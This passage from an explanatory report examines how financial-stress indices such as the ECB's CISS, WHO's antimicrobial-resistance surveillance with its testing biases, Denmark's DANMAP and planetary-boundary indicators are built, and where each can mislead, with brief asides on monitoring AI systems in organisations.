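The gap measures risk that is building up, while other indicators measure stress that is already present. Those stress indicators can be at their lowest when the danger is growing fastest, because lenders and investors are confident during a boom.

The European Central Bank's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS) is a widely used example. Central banks and regulators from Sweden to China have copied its design, according to Chavleishvili and Kremer. Holló and colleagues built it from 15 measures, three for each of five parts of the financial system: money markets, bonds, shares, financial institutions such as banks and insurers, and foreign exchange. Most of the 15 track price swings, large losses, or the extra interest that lenders demand from riskier borrowers.

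These measures come in different units, so each one is first ranked against its own history. In a record of 1,000 weeks, the 900th-lowest reading becomes 0.9 and the highest becomes 1. Ranking stops a few extreme values from dominating the index, but it loses some information, since a reading just above the old record scores the same as a reading ten times higher. The stress score for each part of the system is the average of its three ranked measures.

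The last step combines the five scores:

CISS = (w ∘ s) C (w ∘ s)′

Here s lists the five scores and w lists their weights. The symbol ∘ means that each score is multiplied by its weight, and ′ turns the resulting row into a column. C is a table of the correlations between the scores. The formula multiplies together the two weighted scores and the correlation for every pair of segments, then adds up the results. Investors use the same arithmetic to calculate the risk of a portfolio, which is greater when its assets tend to fall together.

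In the 2012 version, Holló and colleagues weighted each segment by how strongly its stress had affected industrial production. Financial institutions received 25%, bonds 22%, foreign exchange 20%, money markets 19% and shares 14%. The correlations change every week, and the influence of old data halves roughly every ten weeks.

Suppose that all five scores are 0.8. If every correlation is 1, the index is 0.8², or 0.64. It falls to 0.39 if every correlation between different segments is 0.5, and to 0.13 if they are all zero. The same average stress can therefore produce very different readings, depending on how closely the segments have been moving together. But high correlations do not raise the index much if the scores are low. Around 2005, the segments were closely correlated because all of them were calm, and the index was very low.

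That reading came only two years before the crisis. The index first reached an extreme level in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended three investment funds, and it peaked in November 2008. Holló and his co-authors designed it to measure systemic stress, which they describe as risk that has already materialised, rather than to give advance warning.

The CISS therefore needs a different kind of test. Holló and colleagues checked whether its peaks matched well-known episodes, such as the 1987 stock market crash and the failure of Lehman Brothers, and found that all the extreme ones did. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because designers make many choices when they build such an index and have only a few crises to check them against. Their stronger result comes from a statistical model with separate high-stress and low-stress states. In the low-stress state, a rise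 in the index had no significant effect on output, while in the high-stress state industrial production collapsed. The readings also changed little as new data arrived. Values calculated only from the data available at the time differed from full-record values by 0.015 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A more recent evaluation suggests that the index has some predictive power, but only over short horizons. In *CISS of death*, Chavleishvili and Kremer (2025) found that a new daily version forecast severe short-term falls in growth better than other financial indicators did. They also report that every recession in their American data coincided with high stress, though some periods of high stress came without a recession. Kremer helped design the original index, so an independent test would be welcome.

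The economist Jon Danielsson argues in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator* that the CISS is always wrong, being too low before a crisis and too high after one. In August 2017 he found it near its historical low and doubted that the world was really that safe. He worries that authorities who used it to set capital buffers would let capital fall when it should rise. This is a good argument against treating a low reading as a sign of safety. It is a weaker argument against using a high reading to decide when to release a buffer, because that decision depends on whether banks are in trouble now. The BIS tests found that credit spreads, which gave poor early warning in the table above, were better than the gap at indicating when to release capital.

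### The ESRB dashboard

The ESRB shows both kinds of measure in one dashboard. The 12 June 2026 edition has 71 numbered indicators in eight groups: links between institutions, the wider economy, credit, funding, markets, bank and insurer solvency, the structure of the financial sector, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The CISS is the first indicator in the first group, and the credit gap is in the second group.

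The disclaimer that the dashboard is "not an early-warning system" gives no reasons, but the indicators themselves suggest several.

Many financial-stability indicators can be worrying whether they are high or low. According to the ESRB, fast growth in lending may mean that banks are lending to people who cannot repay, while slow growth may mean that they are failing to support the economy. Low lending margins may encourage excessive borrowing, and high ones may shut firms out of credit. Analysts therefore have to decide which problem a country has before they can interpret these indicators.

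Few of the indicators have a threshold, and those thresholds may not come from back-tests. The charts of government finances, for instance, have lines at 60% of GDP for debt and 3% for the deficit. These are the limits in the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, an agreement on budget discipline, and crossing one does not mean that a financial crisis is likely.

The number of indicators would also be a problem. If each of the 71 had a false-alarm rate of only 5% and their errors were independent, at least one would signal in 97% of quiet periods. To use them as an alarm, the ESRB would need a rule for combining them and would have to test that rule against past crises.

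Some indicators also depend on the opinions of investors in the markets they are meant to monitor. The dashboard uses the price of insurance against default to estimate the chance that two or more large banking groups will default within a year. If investors are complacent, both the price and the estimate will be low.

Events in early 2026 illustrate why readers have to distinguish present stress from growing risk. In late February the CISS was still low, according to *Indikatoren zur Risikolage im Finanzsystem* (2026), a review by Bankenverband, a German banking association. Less than two weeks later, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gave a much more worrying assessment in its *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026), which said that record share valuations had increased the risk of a correction. ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, warned of disorderly falls that could spread across markets,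 according to Cyprus Mail's *EU markets regulator warns of high systemic stress and price swings* (2026). Both assessments could be right, since markets can be calm and overpriced at the same time, but anyone who looked only at the CISS would have missed the risk ESMA described.

### Buffers held without a signal

Some authorities, including those in the United Kingdom and Sweden, require banks to hold releasable capital even in ordinary times. Supervisors call this a positive neutral buffer, and authorities can still raise it during a boom.

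The BIS figures give a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. Suppose again that crises follow 4% of years. In 1,000 country-years, an authority that acted only when the gap signalled would act in about 130 and miss about 13 of the 40 crises. Holding the buffer all the time would cover those 13 but require 870 more years of protection, or about 66 for each extra crisis. Permanent protection is therefore better if the damage the buffer prevents in a crisis is more than about 66 times its annual cost. This calculation treats the buffer as either present or absent, but an authority can hold a small one permanently and add to it when the gap rises.

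It also leaves out an important benefit, protection against shocks unrelated to credit. No measure of borrowing could have predicted Covid-19. The CISS surged when the pandemic arrived, but in Chavleishvili and Kremer's 2021 model, most of the economic damage came from the fall in output itself and only a small part from financial stress. Banks still faced possible losses, and Škrinjarić cites research finding that relaxing capital requirements helped support the supply of credit. An authority can relax a buffer only if banks already hold one.

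However, other studies that Škrinjarić cites found that activating the buffer made mortgages more expensive, and that lending in Canada fell when foreign authorities tightened their buffers. A permanent buffer imposes some of these costs even when no indicator warns of a crisis. It may also be less useful than expected if banks are reluctant to let their capital fall in a crisis, when investors are watching them closely.

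An organisation that delegates work to AI could hold a similar reserve, such as enough trained loan officers to process applications by hand. Unlike capital, this reserve would shrink if it went unused, because loan officers who never assess applications gradually forget how.

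## Case counts: surveillance of antimicrobial resistance across people, animals and the environment

New York could count its NDM cases because one health department could require every laboratory in the city to report them. The World Health Organization (WHO) tries to track resistant infections worldwide, but the countries supplying its data vary greatly in how many patients they test.

### From one patient to a global figure

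Suppose a woman arrives at a provincial hospital with a high fever, and her doctor suspects a bloodstream infection. The doctor gives her an antibiotic that usually works and may send a blood sample to a laboratory. If bacteria grow from the sample, technicians identify the species and test it against several drugs. Bacteria that keep growing at a set concentration of a drug count as resistant to it.

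The laboratory passes the result to a national coordination centre, with basic details such as the patient's age and sex and whether the infection began in hospital. The country then submits its data to WHO's Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS), which started in 2015. *Diagnostic Bacteriology in District Hospitals in Sub-Saharan Africa* explains that GLASS relies on laboratory results from routine patient care. If the doctor doesn't send a sample, the woman's infection does not appear in the data.

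Hospital errors can also end up in the global figure. Researchers tried out the GLASS method in three provincial hospitals in Thailand and found high resistance in infections that patients seemed to have caught outside hospital. However, some of the bacteria may have been living harmlessly on the patients, and some of the infections may have begun in hospital. *Feasibility, Challenges, and Benefits of Global Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance System Implementation* concludes that incomplete data and contaminated specimens may make its results invalid. An analyst who saw only the totals would probably have missed these problems.

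### What WHO reported in 2025

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections from 2016 to 2023. For 2023, 104 countries and territories sent data, up from 25 in 2016. The report includes eight kinds of bacteria, 22 antibiotics and four types of infection (bloodstream, urinary, gastrointestinal and gonorrhoeal). It covers 93 combinations of these, such as *E. coli* in the blood tested against one drug.

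The best-known finding is that about one in six confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. WHO got this figure by estimating the level of resistance for each of the 93 combinations and taking the median, 17.2%. A rare combination therefore counts as much as a common one, and the result is not the share of patients whose treatment would fail.

WHO puts median resistance in gonorrhoea at about 1 in 125, but resistance varies widely between drugs. It is 75% for ciprofloxacin and 12.6% for azithromycin, and the median is low because resistance to the other four drugs is below 1%. That low resistance helps patients who can get one of those four drugs, but not patients whose clinic stocks only ciprofloxacin.

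The regional medians differ by a factor of more than three.

| WHO region | Countries that reported for 2023 | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 31.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 30.0% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 19.6% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 14.7% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 10.2% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 9.1% |

Country participation is a crude measure of coverage because a country counts as reporting whether it sends results from every hospital or only a handful. South-East Asia can therefore have nearly full participation and still test few of its patients.

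WHO had enough data to track trends from 2018 to 2023 for only 16 combinations of bacterium and antibiotic. Its summary says resistance rose in 40% of them and its press release says "over 40%", but the summary describes seven increases, which would be 44%. All seven involve resistance to carbapenems or ciprofloxacin in Gram-negative bacteria, whose extra outer membrane keeps many drugs out.

WHO gives these increases as relative changes, so they need to be read together with the level of resistance. In bloodstream infections, resistance to the carbapenem imipenem rose by 15.3% a year in *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and by 12.5% a year in *E. coli*. At those rates, resistance would have risen from about 8% in 2018 to the reported 16.7% in 2023 in *Klebsiella*, and from perhaps 1.3% to 2.4% in *E. coli*. These similar relative increases therefore added about eight resistant infections per hundred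 in *Klebsiella* and about one per hundred in *E. coli*.

### Adjusting for who was tested

Raw resistance rates in two countries may differ only because their hospitals tested different mixes of patients. Suppose that in both countries, 30% of infections in older patients and 10% of infections in younger patients are resistant. If older patients supply 80% of the samples in the first country and 40% in the second, the raw rates will be 26% and 18%. Giving the age groups the same weights in both countries removes this difference.

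Gwen Knight, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, explains in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report* that WHO's model does something similar. The model is Bayesian, meaning it combines prior assumptions with data to give a range of plausible values, and it allows resistance to vary with age and sex. It also includes each country's surveillance coverage, which is the number of infections with test results relative to the population. The model estimates how resistance varies with coverage, then predicts what resistance might be if coverage were higher.

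The correction for coverage is much less secure than the one for age. Lowering the figures of countries that test few people is right if they report high resistance only because they test the sickest patients, but wrong if they really do have more resistance. These cases are hard to distinguish because the model has no separate measurement of resistance among untested patients. The model's published ranges do not resolve this, since they are reliable only if it describes the testing correctly. One such range is WHO's estimate that imipenem resistance in *Klebsiella* bloodstream infections in South-East Asia is between 30.3% and 53.1%.

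WHO also scored how complete each country's data were. Dawn's *AMR data* lists four parts to the score: the state of the national surveillance system, how well it represents the country, the amount of data on each type of infection, and the detail about patients. The overall score for the 104 reporting countries was 53.8%. Of these countries, 48 said they had all the core components WHO recommends, such as laboratory quality checks.

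A country can do well on one part and badly on another, so the parts are more useful than the total. According to Dawn, Pakistan's data on infection types and patient details were complete, but its data on health facilities, inpatients and outpatients needed improvement. Pakistan therefore described its tested patients well but was less able to show which patients they represented. Complete data can also be inaccurate, since a laboratory can fill in every field for a contaminated sample.

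### How selective testing inflates resistance

Doctors often send a sample only after the first antibiotic has failed. Patients with susceptible infections tend to recover on that first drug, so the laboratory never sees them.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 infections, or 15%, are resistant, and doctors send samples from 80% of the resistant cases but only 20% of the susceptible ones. The laboratory receives 120 resistant samples and 170 susceptible ones, so it reports that 120 out of 290 infections, or 41%, are resistant. The reported level is nearly three times the true one even though every test is correct.

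The size of the error depends only on the ratio between the two testing rates, which is 4 in this example:

observed odds = true odds × ratio

The true odds of resistance are the number of resistant infections divided by the number of susceptible ones, 150/850, or about 0.18. Four times that is about 0.71, or 41% resistant. If doctors tested 40% of the resistant cases and 10% of the susceptible ones, the laboratory would receive half as many samples and report the same 41%. Collecting more samples therefore does not correct the bias unless it changes the ratio between the two testing rates.

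The formula also gives the true level from the reported one. If a hospital reports 41% and the ratio is 2, the true level is 26%. If the ratio is 1, meaning that doctors test both groups equally, 41% is correct. A hospital could estimate its own ratio by testing every patient with a suspected infection for a month and comparing the result with an ordinary month, which is much less work than testing everyone permanently.

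Better testing can hide a real increase in resistance. Suppose the hospital starts testing 60% of its susceptible cases while true resistance rises from 15% to 25%. Of 1,000 infections, the laboratory now tests 200 resistant and 450 susceptible ones, so the official figure falls by ten points, to 31%, even though resistance has risen.

This is why Knight takes the upward trends in WHO's report more seriously than the levels. The number of bloodstream infections with test results, relative to population, grew by a median of 20% a year between 2016 and 2023. If the extra tests mostly went to milder cases, they should have lowered measured resistance, so a rise despite them is probably real. Knight allows for one exception, when laboratories look especially hard for a resistant strain that worries them. Measured resistance could also have risen because the new tests came from hospitals with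 sicker patients than those already in the system. Even so, the rise in carbapenem resistance looks well supported, since American laboratories found a similar rise in NDM without using WHO's data.

An organisation that monitors AI could make the same mistake. If a bank examined only the automated loan decisions applicants complained about, it would overestimate how often the system wrongly refuses people. It would also learn almost nothing about bad loans the system approved, because applicants rarely complain about being approved.

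### Why the thinnest data show the most resistance

WHO found that, across 95 countries, lower testing coverage was strongly correlated with higher median resistance in bloodstream infections (r = −0.74).

Selective testing would produce this pattern. In countries with few laboratories, the data often come from a few large referral hospitals, which receive patients whose earlier treatment has failed. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 1.3% of clinical laboratories are designated to test for bacteria, and 18% of those, or about two in every thousand clinical laboratories, have automated equipment for testing resistance.

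But a shortage of laboratories can also increase resistance itself. A doctor who cannot find out which drug will work may prescribe a broad-spectrum one to be safe, and heavy use of such drugs favours the bacteria that survive them. Poor infection control then helps those bacteria spread. WHO found a slightly stronger correlation (r = −0.77) between resistance and a general index of access to health services. Countries with weak health services tend to have both little testing and conditions that favour resistance, so comparing countries cannot show how much of the pattern comes from each.

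WHO also reviewed published studies, which often reported even higher resistance than the surveillance data. WHO treats the review as corroboration, but adds that the higher figures probably reflect a bias towards large referral hospitals. That weakens the corroboration considerably, because both sources may overstate resistance for the same reason. A better check would be to test a random sample of patients in ordinary clinics, including those who recover on the first drug.

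If the true level of resistance is 15%, the usual antibiotic might still be a reasonable first choice for a moderately ill patient, but at 41% it probably would not be. If officials accept the inflated figure and tell doctors to switch to a stronger drug, they may speed up resistance to that drug too.

### How old the figures are

WHO released its report on 13 October 2025, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a notice from PAHO, its regional office for the Americas. The report's newest data were from 2023, so even the most recent infections had occurred more than 21 months earlier. WHO does not seem to have published a new edition of the resistance figures in 2026. In mid-November 2026, its officials were still using the 2023 result, which The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026)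 described as the latest global data.

A delay of two or three years can matter even for something that changes slowly. Carbapenem resistance in *Klebsiella* was growing by 15.3% a year. If it continued at that rate, it rose from the 16.7% measured for 2023 to about 22% by 2025, when the report came out.

Some surveillance systems report faster. By November 2026, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's public health agency, had published data for 2025. Bloodstream infections with resistant *Klebsiella* had risen by 72%, according to cash.ch's *ECDC*, while the EU's target for 2030 was a 5% reduction. The figures came early enough to show that the target was becoming harder to reach, but they did not by themselves make any government act.

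### Denmark's joined-up system

Resistant bacteria can move between people, animals, food and water, so counting cases only in hospitals may miss where a problem starts. Denmark has tracked resistance in people, animals and food together since 1995 through its DANMAP programme. According to *Summary DANMAP 2024* (Duarte, Pessoa and colleagues, 2025), pharmacies, vets and feed mills supply data on antibiotic use, hospital laboratories send results from patients, and inspectors collect samples from slaughterhouses and shops. A national food institute and a public health institute then analyse the results together.

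Having both sets of data helps narrow down where a problem comes from. In 2016, Danish laboratories found carbapenemase-producing bacteria, the group that includes NDM and KPC, in 99 patients. By 2025 the number was 591, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Flere danske patienter får påvist resistente bakterier* (2026). DANMAP also looks for these bacteria in healthy farm animals and retail meat every year and has not yet found any, so Danish farms are an unlikely source. Patient records point to travel and to spread within hospitals. In 2024, hospitals and other institutions had 33 outbreaks with 166 new patients, and 101 people had probably picked up the bacteria abroad. For another 142 patients, nobody knew the likely origin.

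DANMAP researchers also compared 2,068 samples of *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, an important class of antibiotics. Of these, 1,300 came from human bloodstream infections and the rest from animals and meat. The researchers found little overlap between the combinations of genetic strain and resistance gene in people and those in animals or meat. DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) says there is still no clear evidence that these animal bacteria cause bloodstream infections in Danes.

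That finding does not rule out a connection, because bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another. A gene could move from a chicken strain to a human strain even if the chicken strain never makes anyone ill. Some genes were found in both poultry and people, and the most common ones in turkey meat were also the two most common in people.

Even in a system this thorough, counts depend on how hard people look. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of samples with vancomycin-resistant enterococci, another hospital bacterium, fell by 15%, from 722 to 613. Duarte and colleagues think this was probably because hospitals were paying less attention to finding the bacteria, and they warn hospitals not to neglect outbreaks. More testing can also raise counts. *E. coli* bloodstream infections rose by 30% in a decade, but the share of Danes who had a blood test for bacteria also rose, by 21%.

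Denmark has attached a threshold and a response to one of its indicators. Since 2010, under the Yellow Card scheme, officials have monitored antibiotic use on individual pig farms. If a farm's average use over nine months exceeds a limit based on its size, they can order the farmer to bring it below the limit within nine months. Since 2016, officials have counted each dose of the drugs that matter most in human medicine as ten. The share of pigs under treatment on an average day fell from about 3.7% in 2010 to 3.3% in 2024, although other rules changed during the same period.

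The national target for pigs has been less effective. The government wanted an 8% cut in antimicrobial use by the end of 2023, but the country missed the target and the government moved the deadline to 2027. A farmer who exceeds the limit, by contrast, can receive an order with a deadline. In 2025, use in pigs rose by 2% to almost 75 tonnes, according to the animal welfare group Dyrenes Beskyttelse's *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), which cites DANMAP.

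### Use and resistance across Europe

At the European Commission's request, ECDC works with the EU's food safety and medicines agencies, EFSA and EMA, on a larger version of this comparison, known as JIACRA. The agencies use existing data to look for statistical links between antibiotic use and resistance in people and food-producing animals. Their *Fourth joint inter-agency report on integrated analysis of antimicrobial agent consumption* (2024) covers 2019 to 2021.

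AMR Insights' *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food-producing animals* summarises the agencies' results. Between 2014 and 2021, antibiotic use in food-producing animals fell by 44%, while use in people stayed fairly stable. Greater use of certain antibiotics was associated with more resistance to them. Resistance in people was also associated with resistance in animals, which was linked to antibiotic use in animals. In some of the countries that cut their use significantly, more of the *E. coli* from animals and people became susceptible to antibiotics. The agencies concluded that measures to reduce antibiotic use had been effective in many countries.

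The conclusion is plausible because antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones more room to multiply. Use and resistance also fell together over several years, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries in a single year. But a government that restricts antibiotics on farms may be improving hospital hygiene at the same time, and the agencies' multivariate analysis can account for other causes like this only if they were measured.

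Antibiotic use and resistance can move in opposite directions, as they did in Danish cattle in 2024. Antibiotic use rose by 4%, with the most notable increase in young animals, yet the share of *E. coli* from calves that was sensitive to every drug tested rose by 11 percentage points. DTU National Food Institute says it cannot explain this from its data. One such year does not refute the link between use and resistance, because resistance may respond slowly, or the measured level may depend on which animals inspectors happened to sample.

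Resistance to one drug can also come from the use of another. Nearly half of one type of disease-causing *E. coli* from Danish pigs resisted gentamicin in 2024. Duarte and colleagues link the increase in resistance to the use of apramycin, a related drug, because most genes that protect bacteria from gentamicin also protect them from apramycin. An analyst who compared gentamicin resistance only with gentamicin use would miss this link.

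Association is useful for choosing what to investigate. To establish a cause, researchers also need other evidence, such as closely related strains in animals and their handlers, or a trial in which some farms cut antibiotic use and similar farms do not.

### One organism in three places

DANMAP depends on laboratories, prescription databases and regular inspections, which many countries don't have. WHO's Tricycle protocol is a cheaper design for those countries. It tracks one indicator, *E. coli* that produce extended-spectrum beta-lactamases (ESBLs), enzymes that break down many common antibiotics, including third-generation cephalosporins.

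Teams look for these bacteria in people, the food chain and the environment. They test hospital patients with bloodstream infections and healthy pregnant women, who may carry the bacteria in their gut without being ill. They also sample chickens from markets, river water from upstream and downstream of a city, sewage, and run-off from slaughter sites.

The pregnant women are valuable to the design because they come for routine check-ups, not after an antibiotic has failed, so their results largely avoid the testing bias in hospital data. They are not a random sample of the population, but if resistance rose among them, it would be hard to attribute the rise to doctors sending in more of their worst cases.

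Researchers who used the protocol in Indonesia and Madagascar found the bacteria in people, chickens and the environment, so a health ministry cannot deal with the problem through a hospital programme alone. The findings do not show which way the bacteria are moving, since dirty water could have carried them from people to chickens or from chickens to people. A higher concentration downstream of a city than upstream suggests that the city is adding bacteria to the river, but the sewage may mix waste from homes, hospitals and markets.

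Surveillance that follows one organism can also miss resistance that appears first in another species or depends on a gene nobody is testing for. The gene *mcr-1* spread unnoticed before its discovery.

### Who pays for the testing

The Danish state pays for DANMAP, so researchers can compare its results over three decades. Many poorer countries depend partly on foreign donors such as the Fleming Fund, a British aid programme that helps countries build laboratories and surveillance systems. The fund's *WHO launches the Global Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance (GLASS) Report 2025* mentions a £5.8 million grant to support Indonesia from 2024 to 2026. Such a grant can pay for equipment and training, but laboratories still need staff and chemicals after it ends.

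WHO's budget has also come under pressure. The United States, long its largest donor, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. It is hard to predict how this will affect resistance data, because GLASS depends on both WHO's staff and the countries that send results.

In WHO's 2026 survey of 183 countries, 173 had a plan for dealing with antimicrobial resistance, compared with 79 in 2017. Only 22% had funded and fully implemented their plan, and just over half had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance, according to KBC's *WHO warns of gaps in global flight against antimicrobial resistance* (2026). Governments assessed themselves in this survey, so the true situation may be worse. Only 36% had a national laboratory able to test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors, against a target of 80% by 2030. In May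 2026, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a new ten-year plan, and member states again called for more money and better surveillance, according to Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance* (2026).

Cuts to testing can distort resistance figures before they stop them altogether. The hospital in the earlier example tests 80% of its resistant infections and 60% of its susceptible ones. With true resistance at 15%, it finds 120 resistant cases among 630 samples, or 19%. If it loses its funding, it will probably keep testing patients whose treatment has failed and drop many of the others. Once it tests only 20% of the susceptible cases, it reports 41% again, although true resistance is still 15%. If it then has to ration tests even for failed treatments, it will also find fewer resistant cases. Officials could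 then disagree about whether resistance is getting worse, depending on whether they look at the percentage or the count.

A hospital can limit the damage by protecting the budget for testing a small, fixed sample, such as every patient with a suspected bloodstream infection during the same two weeks each year. The results would be less precise than those from a full year of testing, but officials could compare them with the previous year's. A country that stops testing altogether loses that comparison permanently, because nobody can later take samples from patients who have recovered or died.

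## Expert-set limits: planetary-boundaries accounting

Researchers use expert judgement to set the limits in the planetary-boundaries framework because they cannot count past collapses of the conditions that support farming and cities. Health agencies, by contrast, can count resistant infections because there are many of them.

Johan Rockström led the international team that developed the framework in 2009, according to Mongabay (2025). Researchers refined it in 2015 and 2023. Since 2024, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany has published a yearly assessment called the Planetary Health Check.

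### How researchers set a boundary

Researchers first choose a process that helps keep the planet stable, such as the climate or the ozone layer. They then choose one or two control variables to represent its condition. The framework has nine processes and 13 control variables.

The next step is to estimate how risk grows as a variable moves away from its values in the Holocene, the fairly stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence used for this estimate, including large scientific assessments, computer models, studies of how ecosystems recover, and possible tipping points.

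This evidence rarely establishes a single dangerous value, so researchers use a range. They set the boundary at the cautious end and a "high-risk line" at the other, and call the values in between the zone of increasing risk.

| What researchers measure | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Extra energy trapped by human activity (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
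| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
| Plant growth taken by people (share of the pre-industrial total) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Remaining forest (share of original cover) | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% |
| Mined phosphorus put on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
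| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Difference in airborne particles between hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone in the upper atmosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |
| Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing | 0% | none | "transgressed" |

For forests, aragonite and ozone, lower values are worse.

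### Carbon dioxide, step by step

Before the industrial revolution, the air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, so the boundary of 350 ppm allows a rise of 70 ppm. By the 2025 assessment, the rise was 143 ppm, about twice that amount, which put the concentration 73% of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line.

Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*, gives a carbon dioxide concentration of 426 ppm for the following year's assessment and says the concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987. If it keeps rising by 3 ppm a year, it will reach 450 ppm in about 2034.

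The second climate variable gives a more alarming picture. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that the Earth retains because of human activity, and at 2.97 watts per square metre it is already almost twice the high-risk value. It includes the effects of other greenhouse gases, such as methane, and of particles that cool the planet. A standard approximation for the part due to carbon dioxide is:

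forcing = 5.35 × ln(concentration / 280)

At 350 ppm, this gives 1.2 watts, close to the boundary of 1.0. At 450 ppm, the high-risk line for carbon dioxide, it gives 2.5 watts, far above the high-risk line of 1.5 watts. Carbon dioxide alone would reach 1.5 watts at about 371 ppm. The two high-risk lines therefore agree only if something else, such as cooling particles, offsets about a watt of the warming.

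The 2026 assessment placed climate change in the high-risk zone, according to Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'* (2026). Carbon dioxide was still 24 ppm below its own high-risk line, so the rating appears to be based on radiative forcing. Someone who tracked only carbon dioxide would have thought the world had about eight years left before reaching that zone.

### How the ocean became the seventh breach

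The 2025 assessment found that people had pushed seven of the nine processes past their boundaries. Ocean acidification was the only new breach.

The ocean absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. This makes the water more acidic and reduces the supply of carbonate, which corals and many shell-forming animals need. Many of them build with aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. Aragonite's saturation state measures the dissolved calcium and carbonate in seawater relative to the level at which aragonite neither forms nor dissolves. Unprotected aragonite dissolves when the saturation state is below 1, but some animals have trouble well before it falls that far.

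Researchers set the boundary at 80% of the ocean's pre-industrial saturation state. Sakschewski and colleagues used a new estimate of 3.57 for 1750, which puts the boundary at 2.86. The 2025 value was 2.84, or 79.6% of the pre-industrial level, so the ocean had barely crossed the boundary.

If the estimate for 1750 had been 3.54, the boundary would have been 2.83 and the ocean would still have been within it. A limit of 79% would have had the same effect. Nobody measured aragonite saturation in 1750, so researchers have to reconstruct it, and an error of less than 1% could reverse the finding. Rockström told Mongabay that the finding drew on new observations and a refined method.

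The ocean is still acidifying, whether or not it has crossed the boundary, and Sakschewski and colleagues report shell damage in polar and coastal waters. As with antibiotic resistance, the trend is more certain than the level. But part of the rise from six crossed boundaries to seven came from a better estimate of ocean conditions in 1750, and a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that something had suddenly happened to the ocean in 2025.

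The freshwater figures changed for a similar reason. The 2024 edition used data for 1995 to 2005, while the 2025 edition used data for 2010 to 2019 and also revised the boundaries. Comparing the two editions therefore mixes real change over more than a decade with the change in method. The newer data were already at least five years old when the 2025 edition came out.

The 2026 edition, published on 21 September 2026, reported no new breaches. Thompson reports that all seven breached boundaries were at their worst recorded values. Live Science lists climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities in the high-risk zone, and ocean acidification, freshwater and land use in the zone of increasing risk.

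### Novel entities: a limit on ignorance

Novel entities include plastics, synthetic chemicals and genetically modified organisms. They are so numerous, and have so many possible effects, that nobody can measure their combined harm. The control variable therefore tracks missing knowledge, using the share of synthetic chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing.

The boundary for novel entities is 0% untested chemicals, so a single untested chemical breaches it. The finding that it has been breached is therefore very secure but not very informative, because it would be the same whether 1% or 90% of chemicals were untested. Sakschewski and colleagues give no percentage for 2025. They still place novel entities in the high-risk zone, which has no defined threshold, arguing that existing knowledge is sufficient to do so. They also say that the burden grew from 2024 to 2025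 because production and waste increased while regulation lagged behind. Both judgements may well be right, but neither is based on a measurement of the control variable, the percentage of chemicals that are untested.

Even a precise percentage could mislead. Suppose companies sell 1,000 chemicals and have tested 600 of them, so the indicator, the untested share, is 40%. They test another 300, find that 50 are harmful, and keep selling all 1,000. The indicator falls to 10%, although the same substances are entering the rivers. If sales of a tested but toxic pesticide then double, the indicator stays at 10%.

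Testing can also miss the most important harm. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators in the 1930s. These gases are not very poisonous and do not burn, so they would have passed the obvious safety tests of the time. Chemists did not work out until the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer.

The best reason to measure ignorance anyway is that many of these substances last a long time and nobody can recall them. Rockström told Mongabay that an expedition through the Arctic's Northwest Passage found microplastics in every sample. If regulators wait until they can measure the damage, they may be too late to prevent it. They can act on the untested share straight away by requiring tests before sale, and an organisation could apply the same idea to the AI systems it uses. But the share is a poor estimate of damage, so Sakschewski and colleagues propose additional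 indicators to follow groups of substances, such as plastics, from production to their effects on the Earth.

### Why researchers count breaches

"Seven of nine" is a count of the boundaries crossed. An average would be harder to defend because a good reading for ozone would offset a bad one for forests, even though a healthy ozone layer cannot replace a rainforest.

An average also requires a common scale. One option is to score each variable like this:

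score = (value − boundary) / (high-risk line − boundary)

The score is 0 at the boundary and 1 at the high-risk line. In 2025, carbon dioxide scores 0.73, forests 0.76, the ocean 0.18 and nitrogen 5.15. Ozone scores −0.62 because it is still on the safe side of its boundary.

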